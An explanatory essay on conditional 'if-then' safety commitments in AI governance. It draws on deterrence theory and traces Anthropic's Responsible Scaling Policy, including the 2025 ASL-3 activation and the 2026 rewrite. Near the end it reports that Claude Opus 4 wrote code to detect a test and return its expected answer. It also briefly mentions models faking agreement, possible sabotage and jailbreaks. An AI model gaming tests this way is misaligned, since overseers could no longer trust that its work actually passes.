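# Conditional and automatic safety commitments in AI governance

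## What a safety trigger is and how it can deter or provoke

A conditional safety commitment is a promise or threat to act if a stated condition is met. In AI governance it usually has the form "if X happens, we will do Y". X is the trigger, the stated event or finding that leads to the response. It may be a dangerous ability in a new model, an accident, a rival's conduct or just the completion of a model. Y is the response, which may be a safeguard, a pause in development, a report to a government or, between hostile states, an attack.

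Many of these commitments come from frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so they test whether it can, for example, break into computer systems or guide a novice through making a pathogen. The results of these tests, called evaluations, often serve as triggers.

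Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the standard version in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer or regulator states that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that work will stop if they are not ready. His main example is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot store the weights this securely should not even keep the model.

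Writing the commitment down before any such model exists makes agreement easier. People who expect the dangerous ability soon and people who expect it never can sign the same text, since the second group expects to pay for little more than the tests. Committing early also matters strategically. By the time the model exists, the developer has spent the money and its competitors are close behind, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that the model is still well short of the threshold. An earlier promise is worth something only if it constrains that later choice. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) counts the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract.

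### Four questions to ask of a trigger

Two commitments with nearly the same wording can work very differently depending on what sets off the trigger, who judges whether it has been met, how much choice remains afterwards, and who can change the rule.

Schelling advised anyone making a threat to tie it to visible deeds, even unimportant ones, rather than to intentions. If the use of a weapon is hard to observe, for example, the threat can be to punish carrying one. A capability threshold, meaning a defined level of dangerous ability in a model, is not visible in this way. In Karnofsky's example, the ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon, but nobody will run it. Developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as sets of biology questions, and argue that a model that fails these would also fail the real task. A model may look harmless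 in these tests because the testers prompted it badly, or dangerous because it had memorised similar problems. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that safeguards start when a model appears close to the threshold in testing. A buffer reduces the number of missed dangers but increases the number of false alarms.

Another weakness of sharp thresholds is that the other party can advance in small steps and stop just short. Schelling thought that when the forbidden act is a matter of degree, a small response to each step is more believable than one large response at a critical point.

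Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, notes that others may suspect a committed party of making false claims to justify whatever response suits it. A developer that runs and interprets its own evaluations is open to that suspicion. Myerson would rely on observers who are neither controlled by the committed party nor hostile to it to state publicly whether its response fitted the facts.

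The two economists disagree about how precise the terms should be. Schelling wanted to leave as little room as possible for judgment, because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like to interpret its terms so that it need not be carried out. Myerson doubts that any finite number of words can mark the boundary, and expects the other side to find a way to meet the letter of the condition while defeating its purpose. He therefore prefers general principles and a sympathetic audience to interpret them. Schelling is guarding against evasion by the party that made the commitment, while Myerson is guarding against evasion by the party it is aimed at. Schelling's worry seems more pressing for company promises, since the developer that made the promise also bears the burden of keeping it. An outside judge helps with both kinds of evasion, provided the judge can see the evidence.

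Rules differ in how much choice they leave. Some take effect with no further decision, while others only require a manager to consider whether to act.

**Who can change the rule.** Anthropic promised in 2023 to define each tier of its safety standards by the time its models reached the tier below. In May 2025, when the company released its first model under the third tier, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 text was "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Firstpost reported that in February 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause when a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards. Schelling suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the recipient controls and can enforce or release. By that definition, a policy that its author can edit alone is barely a promise. It is better evidence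 of the company's current intentions than of what the company will do when the policy becomes hard to keep.

### Conditional and automatic rules

A commitment is automatic if its response follows without a new decision once the trigger is met. A rule can be both conditional and automatic because the terms describe different properties, though people sometimes treat them as opposites.

OpenAI has such a rule. According to Fortune (2026), its monitoring tools alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and automatically pause the work if staff cannot resolve the alert in that window. An unresolved alert triggers the pause without anyone having to decide on it. Staff still have some discretion, because they decide what counts as resolving an alert.

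In late 2026, Anthropic made a safety commitment that was conditional but not automatic. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the company's progress on safety and security, "We will extend the delay if we are not satisfied", as quoted in Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The condition is whether the company's own managers are satisfied, which outsiders cannot observe, and extending the delay requires a new decision.

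In the same announcement, Anthropic said it would experiment with a fixed delay of 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help develop the next one. The delay applies whether or not anyone has found a danger, so there is no evaluation result to argue about, but it holds up a harmless model for as long as a harmful one.

Removing discretion makes a response more credible but also harder to call off. Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes any offer binding. Whoever says it first in a face-to-face bargain wins. But if two people bargain by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both stuck with incompatible positions that neither would have chosen. Two automatic commitments can conflict in the same way. A fully automatic response also removes the chance to undo a threat after it has failed, when carrying it out no longer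 serves any purpose and both sides would like to back out.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees this problem in weapons that use AI. Autonomy and speed can make a threatened punishment more credible, but they also weaken any reassurance that complying will prevent it, because the adversary may doubt that anyone could stop the punishment in time.

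### Threats, promises and assurances

The simplest threats only give information. A company that says it will cut prices if its competitor does is describing what it would want to do anyway. It is harder to threaten something the threatener would prefer not to do, such as calling a ruinous strike or starting a nuclear war over a minor incident. Such a threat works only if the threatener can commit itself to following through, for instance by staking its reputation or by handing the decision to an agent who would not suffer the consequences.

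The other party welcomes a promise, unlike a threat, and needs one whenever an agreement leaves somebody a reason to cheat. A promiser gives something up when the promise succeeds, because they then have to deliver, whereas a threatener does so when the threat fails and has to be carried out. Schelling argued that a threat can still be too large even if it would succeed, because threats go off by accident. A dog that guards a house against trespassers, for example, may bite a visitor. If the risk of accident grows with the size of the threat, the threatener should choose the smallest one that works.

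He calculated the smallest probability of punishment that would deter. Suppose the other side gains 1 by defying a threat that is not carried out and loses X if the threat is carried out. A threat to act with probability p deters when p is greater than 1/(1 + X). If the other side would lose nine times as much from punishment as it would gain from defiance, a chance of punishment just above one in ten is enough.

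A threat must also include a promise if it is to deter. Schelling's example in "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, is "One more step and I shoot". This deters only if the listener believes the unspoken promise that the speaker will not shoot if the listener stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. For the same reason, a government that wants spies to come forward has to offer them immunity as well as threaten to hunt them without mercy.

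A threat can conflict with the promise of restraint that accompanies it. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, uses the term "assurance dilemma" for the way a coercer's efforts to make its threats severe and believable undermine the belief that it will hold back if the target complies. Myerson expects weak countries to have more trouble convincing others that they would fight, and powerful countries to have more trouble convincing others that they would not. He adds that voters tend to reward leaders for resolve and to see reassurance as weakness, which makes it harder for powerful countries to provide the reassurance they most need to give. If that is right, a state or company that leads in AI should worry more about whether others believe its promises than about whether they believe its threats.

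### Preemptive and preventive action

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more from it than it would gain. A badly designed threat can instead provoke the action it was meant to stop. The other side may act preemptively, moving first because a rival's harmful move seems imminent, or preventively, acting now to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later.

Schelling illustrates preemption with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to shoot out of the same fear. In his numerical version, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0, so neither side has any reason to start. The result can change if each side also has a known probability of attacking anyway, through error or madness.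 At 20 percent, a side that intends to hold back can expect 0.64 and a side that attacks can expect 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 percent the figures are 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. Mutual fear adds nothing to the danger until the probability passes 50 percent, when both sides switch to attacking and war becomes certain.

An automatic retaliatory system that sometimes fires without cause exposes an adversary to a known probability of unprovoked attack. If that probability is high enough, the adversary's rational response is to strike before the system fires.

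Preventive motives are harder to calm because they do not depend on an attack being near. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the fear that powerful AI could give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on other states and keep that position. They think it is far from clear that such a lead is possible. But a rival government that believes it is, and expects to be at America's mercy afterwards, may be tempted to attack while it still can. The same reasoning lies behind proposals to threaten sabotage against a rival's AI project. A government can ease a preemptive fear by standing its forces down where the other side can see them. This does little to ease a preventive fear, because the rival doubts how a future government with far more power will behave. Schelling noticed early that a nation about to acquire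 an irresistible surprise weapon may have good reason to renounce it, if it can do so believably, before a desperate enemy strikes.

### An example with detection errors

Companies do not bomb each other's data centres. When a company fears falling behind, it speeds up. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause or to race, with these payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
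| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Without commitments, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each of them whatever the other does, because it yields 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together.

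Now A pledges to pause unless it detects B racing, in which case A will race too. If B races, A detects it with probability q. If B pauses, there is a probability f that A wrongly concludes B is racing. Assume that B knows both probabilities and that A reacts quickly enough to deprive B of its head start.

If B pauses, it gets 3 when A reads the situation correctly and 0 when a false alarm sends A racing ahead alone. On average that is 3(1 − f), or 3 − 3f. If B races, it gets 4 when A misses it and 1 when A catches it, an average of 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q. Pausing is at least as good for B when

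3 − 3f ≥ 4 − 3q, which simplifies to q − f ≥ 1/3.

Myerson states the general principle that a threat's deterrent value is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. Here that difference is q − f.

If the detector catches 90 percent of violations (q = 0.9) and has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent (f = 0.1), B expects 2.7 from pausing and 1.3 from racing, so the pledge works. With perfect detection but a false-alarm rate of 70 percent, B expects 0.9 from pausing and 1 from racing, so it races. A detector that catches only 40 percent of violations but never raises a false alarm works better, because B expects 3 from pausing and 2.8 from racing, so it pauses. Raising the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points weakens the pledge exactly as much as raising the rate of missed violations by ten points.

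The exact equality comes from the chosen payoffs, in which a racing B loses 3 points if caught and a pausing B loses 3 points from a false alarm. If pausing alone were worse, say −2 instead of 0, the condition would become 3q − 5f ≥ 1, and false alarms would do more damage than misses. That may be more realistic for a company that thinks it could not survive falling behind.

A's own incentives also affect whether B believes its pledge. A's threat to race if B races is easy to believe, because A would then prefer racing (1) to pausing (0). Its promise to pause if B pauses is harder to believe, because A would get 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word. A false alarm would benefit A by giving it an excuse to race alone. B therefore has reason to distrust any finding that A makes by itself, and an outside judge could strengthen the pledge more than a slightly better detector would.

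A also can't simply make its monitoring more sensitive. Schelling observed that, for a given level of spending on a warning system, reducing the risk of missing an attack increases the risk of a false alarm. An operator who needs less evidence before reacting to aircraft on a radar screen will eventually react to seagulls. When two sides both lower their thresholds, each becomes more likely to be attacked by mistake, which gives each a reason to lower its threshold further. Better equipment usually helps, whichever side owns it, and Schelling thought the richer side might sensibly pay to improve its adversary's warning system.

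## Promises to stop at a capability threshold, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a promise to stop training if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. By the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 had similar frameworks, as Wildeford reported in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*.

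Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, then replaced it on 24 February 2026 with a version that dropped the general promise to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Anthropic's first policy

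Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, in ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

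For each level, the company had to have containment measures, mainly security against theft, in place before it trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone used the model.

A developer can easily overshoot a threshold, because training proceeds in large jumps and testing is slow. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to set its tests to trigger at about one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that just missed the trigger in one test would then reach at most four times that level by the next, which is still below the expected danger point. This works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute.

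If a test raised an alarm and the containment measures were missing, training had to stop almost automatically while staff checked whether the alarm was real, but restarting depended on the company's judgment. After a false alarm, the company would write new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights, and the chief executive and the head of information security would consider deleting them.

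Anthropic also said that when it measured how much a model added to existing risk, it would not count other companies' language models as part of the baseline, since a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. It allowed one emergency exception. If a rogue state or similar actor was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments. Ordinary changes needed board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

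### Conditional or blanket pause

In the autumn of 2023, people who feared a catastrophe from AI disagreed about what kind of pause to ask for. Some wanted an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Others wanted regulators to require a pause only when a model reached a set score in standardised tests. For example, a developer might have to pause if its model could do 80 percent of the subtasks involved in replicating itself, with 80 percent reliability. The developer could continue once it had shown that the associated risk would not arise.

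Supporters of a conditional pause pointed out that pausing later gives safety researchers more capable models to study. They also expected a later pause to last longer, because people should become more willing to pause as evidence of danger becomes easier to see. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on, because hardly anyone objects to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing.

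A blanket ban is simpler to explain than a conditional pause and harder to game, and it can't be triggered too late. Supporters of a conditional pause responded to the timing concern by proposing a low threshold, which models would reach well before they became dangerous. Even that may leave too little time if governments wait for a failed test before they start negotiating, since arms control and climate treaties take years to agree. A single company can stop at once, but less careful competitors may then catch up. Both kinds of pause carry that risk, and both may lead to unusually fast progress once they end.

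Governments backed conditional commitments in May 2024, when the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to a common set of promises. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the promises. Each organisation would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish a framework by the Paris summit. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all. The list of signatories later grew to 20, by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count. Separately, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

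The Seoul commitments extended the form of Anthropic's promise to many more companies but left those companies with most of the control. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. The commitments did not appoint an outside judge, though each company had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in its judgment. A company could also change its approach if it publicly explained why.

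### Karnofsky's design

Karnofsky's two 2024 papers for the Carnegie Endowment explain how such a promise should work. The first, a primer from September, works through the example of chemical and biological weapons from beginning to end.

Karnofsky starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. Someone with the right expertise could make certain weapons on a modest budget, and could perhaps guide a novice through the work remotely. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it for mass killing. An AI model that could replace the expert would make this guidance available to anyone who wanted it. He treats this as a hypothesis, since restrictions on key materials, such as synthetic DNA, might stop even an attacker with excellent advice.

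Karnofsky calls a capability threshold a "tripwire." He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) explains how to choose tripwires. The danger has to be plausible and fairly near, and it has to require safeguards that take a long time to prepare, since a company can adopt the easy ones when needed. He also looked for very large potential damage, with a nontrivial likelihood of losses above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of losses above $10 billion. Fraud is a poor candidate because banks would probably strengthen their defences after the first incidents. His six candidates were help for novices with chemical or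 biological weapons, help for state weapons programmes, much cheaper mass persuasion, stronger state cyber operations, faster discovery of software flaws, and the automation of AI research itself.

The third step is to design evaluations that give early warning. In his second paper, Karnofsky proposes starting from a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a real weapon. Developers can then choose substitutes that are easier to run and that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should act as if the danger were real. To find out which steps in a task matter most, researchers can have a human expert play a future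 AI and advise novices over a chat service. The transcripts show where novices get stuck, and researchers can turn those moments into questions for a model.

The required safeguards then have to guard against two routes to the same advice. An attacker might talk the model out of its refusals, which is called a jailbreak. To prevent this, the developer can train the model to refuse, monitor requests, and hire a "red team" whose attempts to break the protections must fail. An attacker might also steal the weights and remove the refusals with a little extra training, so security against theft is just as important. For the same reason, a developer could not publish the weights of a model past this tripwire.

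If the safeguards are missing, the ban on keeping such a model in practice requires the developer to pause when the warning signs appear. Companies varied in how firmly they bound themselves. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred the company from releasing any model it still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards, and from further developing any model above "high". Google DeepMind named its critical capabilities but planned to decide on the matching safeguards case by case. If a model reached a warning level too soon, Google could pause or add measures such as more precise tests.

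Karnofsky limited the method to dangers that a developer can foresee and prevent. He thought it better to notice and react to harms that build up through many small incidents.

### Why people who disagreed about timing could agree

Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, describes the appeal of if-then commitments from the perspective of METR, the nonprofit that worked out the original idea with Karnofsky and others. Arguments about AI policy often came down to different intuitions about the speed of progress. An if-then commitment let people instead discuss a particular danger, a test for it and a response.

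Sceptics would still have to accept more than testing, since a company has to build its safeguards before a test shows that its model has reached the threshold. Painter counted this preparation as a benefit. Without a commitment, a company's leaders tend to see model development as the core of the business and safety as a pleasant extra. Once they have promised not to proceed without certain safeguards, a weak security team can delay the next product. He had seen companies hire more security and safety staff as a result.

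In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky lists this pressure as the first of his original goals and adds that it never needed ironclad commitments. A company only had to find it embarrassing to fall short. Deterrence and binding agreements between rivals require much more, because others have to believe that the company really would stop. A promise that is too weak for those purposes can still be useful for planning.

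### The ASL-3 activation of May 2025

By the time a model came close to the threshold, Anthropic was working under the second version of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If the company couldn't show this, it would "act as though" the model had reached it. The weapons threshold was now the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons and use them.

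The same revision made a pause less likely. If the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. The company would withdraw a model or delete its weights only if those measures failed, and it expected that to happen rarely. The company still promised to pause training any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place.

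Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections. The system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, distinguished tests that could rule out a danger from harder tests that could confirm it, and Anthropic mostly ran the first kind.

In the most informative test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave average scores of 25 percent to the control group, 42 percent to the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent to the group with Opus 4. The Opus 4 group's score was 2.53 times the control group's. The ratio for the previous model, Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53.

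Anthropic had decided that a multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's multiple was below 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the danger.

That seems right given the size of the trial. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these are standard deviations among participants, with about nine people in a group, the multiple has a standard error of roughly 0.5, and a true value above 2.8 would be unsurprising. No model could have reached the upper mark of 5, because with a control score of 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given a multiple of only 4. *Claude 4 You*, a review of the release, includes this complaint and a reply from Anthropic's side that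 the metric was "a bit weird" and that the company measured the risk in many other ways.

Some other results were more worrying. Opus 4 carried out two long virology exercises by itself. Anthropic treated scores below 50 percent as reassuring and scores above 80 percent as evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one exercise and 72 percent on the other. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

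The evidence was mixed, and Anthropic did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. The company explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had decided after Sonnet 3.7 to protect its next top model whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it expected to need practice. It had also found that testing whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company could not rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist.

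The main protections against misuse were classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at "universal" jailbreaks, methods that consistently get past the safeguards, because an attacker would need help over a long project. It accepted that a single fact might occasionally get through. It also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, ran slower and more accurate checks on past conversations, and let vetted users with legitimate work apply for exemptions.

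Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needed access to the weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired after a limited time. Another control, which Anthropic called preliminary, restricted how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This makes theft slower because the weights are very large files. If they took up one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes per second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them out, and the security team might notice in that time.

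As Karnofsky had hoped, the trigger made Anthropic build expensive protections ahead of time and apply them under uncertainty. It did not show whether Anthropic would pause, because the safeguards were ready. The decision was also not automatic, since managers chose to be cautious and kept the right to remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. Anthropic has not dropped the protections for later models of this class. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it treated that model as capable of helping with known types of chemical or biological weapons and again applied ASL-3 protections.

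The provisional status was also useful to Anthropic. One reader of Obsolete's article asked whether the company had technically kept its 2023 promise to define the next level in time, since it had never found that Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model. A developer that acts on a suspicion can be cautious about the model while leaving unclear which of its other promises now apply.

### Objections and replies

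The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* pointed out that reasonable people would disagree about what counts as a "substantial increase" in risk. It recommended numerical thresholds where possible, but warned that companies might then treat outdated criteria as a checklist. The Opus 4 decision supports both points. Anthropic had two numerical thresholds. One was unreachable, and the company did better by overruling the other than it would have by following it.

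Good measurements are also expensive. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. Early that year Painter warned that the cheaper substitutes were becoming less useful, because it was getting hard to find tasks that models failed. METR had spent months devising AI research problems that would take a human expert eight hours, and models already did about as well as experts had after two hours. Painter suggested that future triggers might depend on incident reports or on how people use a model, and that developers would have to show that their controls work even on a capable model.

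The second problem is that the company judges whether it has kept its own promise. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on the model's abilities and the adequacy of the safeguards. They informed the board and the Trust before going ahead but did not need their consent. Staff could report violations anonymously, and those reports went first to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

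Wildeford thinks outside pressure can partly make up for this. Companies care about their reputations, and courts deciding whether a firm was negligent often look at what others in the industry do, so a widely adopted safeguard can become a legal standard. But courts act only after harm is done, and concern for its reputation did not stop Google in 2025 from formally dropping its 2018 pledge against AI for weapons. Painter wanted outside experts to review each company's evaluations, since a long technical report is little use if nobody qualified reads it. Karnofsky never thought voluntary promises would be enough, and saw them as prototypes that auditors and then regulators would take over. The Federation of American Scientists feared they might instead make regulation seem less urgent. The laws that followed suggest Karnofsky was closer to right.

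It was unclear how binding the promises were meant to be. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. That description is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was enough for the policy to be embarrassing to break.

Security may be the hardest requirement for companies to meet. Painter described firms with fewer than 30 employees working at the frontier of AI research. One person told him that meeting the proposed standards might mean stopping all other work and moving the whole team to security. Experts disagreed about whether any company could meet the highest level, which would protect weights from a determined state, or for how long. Cheaper security tools would help the small firms but would do less to stop foreign intelligence services.

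A company that can't meet a standard has to stop, find an equivalent or change the standard. Anthropic's 2024 text did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" or states that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release of Opus 4, excluded the much larger group of employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. It required protection only against "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people without even temporary access to those systems. The narrower standard may have been a more honest account of what the company could do. But Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to comply, when an outside judge would have been most useful.

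The last objection is that if people had written if-then commitments in 2020, before they had any commercial reason to be lenient, they might well have promised to pause once an AI system appeared to deceive people or fake agreement with its developers' aims. Models have since done things like this. Critics conclude that companies should act as if they had made those promises, and pause until safety researchers agree on a response and the companies have carried it out. They think a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop, whether or not each old warning sign has strictly appeared.

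In a modest example from the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic asked the model to fix some version-checking code, and the model concluded that one of the tests was wrong. It then wrote code that detected when that test was running and returned the answer the test expected. The model openly labelled this code as a workaround, which made the behaviour less sinister. But in 2020, an abstract description of a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour to pass would have sounded like a clear reason for alarm.

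This is also the best reply to the retroactive argument. People in 2020 had to guess what a dangerous system would look like, and some of their guesses would have been poor. Anthropic's first policy allowed for such mistakes by letting the company replace a test that had proved too sensitive, but the company had to pause first and investigate before resuming. When warning signs appeared in the early 2020s, developers mostly reinterpreted the evidence while they continued training. The critics' case is strongest as an objection to reinterpreting evidence without pausing first. It is weaker as a case for a pause that ends only when safety researchers agree, because they may never agree, and a developer that expects a permanent pause has a strong incentive not to acknowledge that the trigger has been met.

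## Anthropic's 2026 policy and promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic cited a similar incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's summary of the argument, declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. This could leave outsiders with a misleading picture of the risk.

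Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February. In it, Anthropic removed the language at the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that called the whole policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also dropped a threshold for models that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in use.

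In return, Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out plans for security and safety work, which the company calls public goals rather than hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives Anthropic's view of how dangerous its models are and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify going ahead. The company must admit in these reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose just as much. The latest version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

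Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives what it calls a collective action problem as the main reason for the rewrite. The danger to society depends on every developer's models, so one company cannot remove it by behaving well. If a careful developer paused while others kept training and selling poorly protected models, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of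 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Staying at the frontier makes the world safer only if Anthropic's research and influence reduce risk by more than its models, and the competitive pressure they create, increase it. Anthropic states this assumption but does not try to measure it. A pause might also change what rivals and governments do. GovAI's analysts thought a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem.

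### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

The policy now centres on a table with four thresholds. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors' actions and, separately, what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
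| A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security |
| People rely heavily on a model that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results | Describe the model, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the model will not do this |
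| AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test the models' alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument covering state-backed thieves, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals |

The phrase "strong argument" replaces the lists of required controls that went with the old safety levels, which Anthropic had come to consider too rigid. The company admits that two developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

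The two columns are close in the first row, where Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation, and much further apart in the fourth. In the fourth row, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, which would protect model weights against theft by states. It also recommends controls that would stop even a company's own chief executive from misusing its models. Anthropic itself promises research towards better security, and says it cannot guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be.

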